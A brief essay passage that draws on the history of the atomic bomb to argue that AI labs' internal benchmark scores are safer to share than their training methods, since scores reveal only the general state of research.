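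The history of the atomic bomb suggests that benchmark scores for internal AI models would be safer to share than training methods. *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* argues that hiding the general state of nuclear research did not prevent an arms race, whereas learning technical details, such as how to crush plutonium inward, probably saved the Soviets about two years. A benchmark score is closer to information about the general state of research, and a training method is closer to a technical detail. A rival could still learn from a score that some level of performance was possible, but would soon learn that anyway, because released models are only months behind internal ones.
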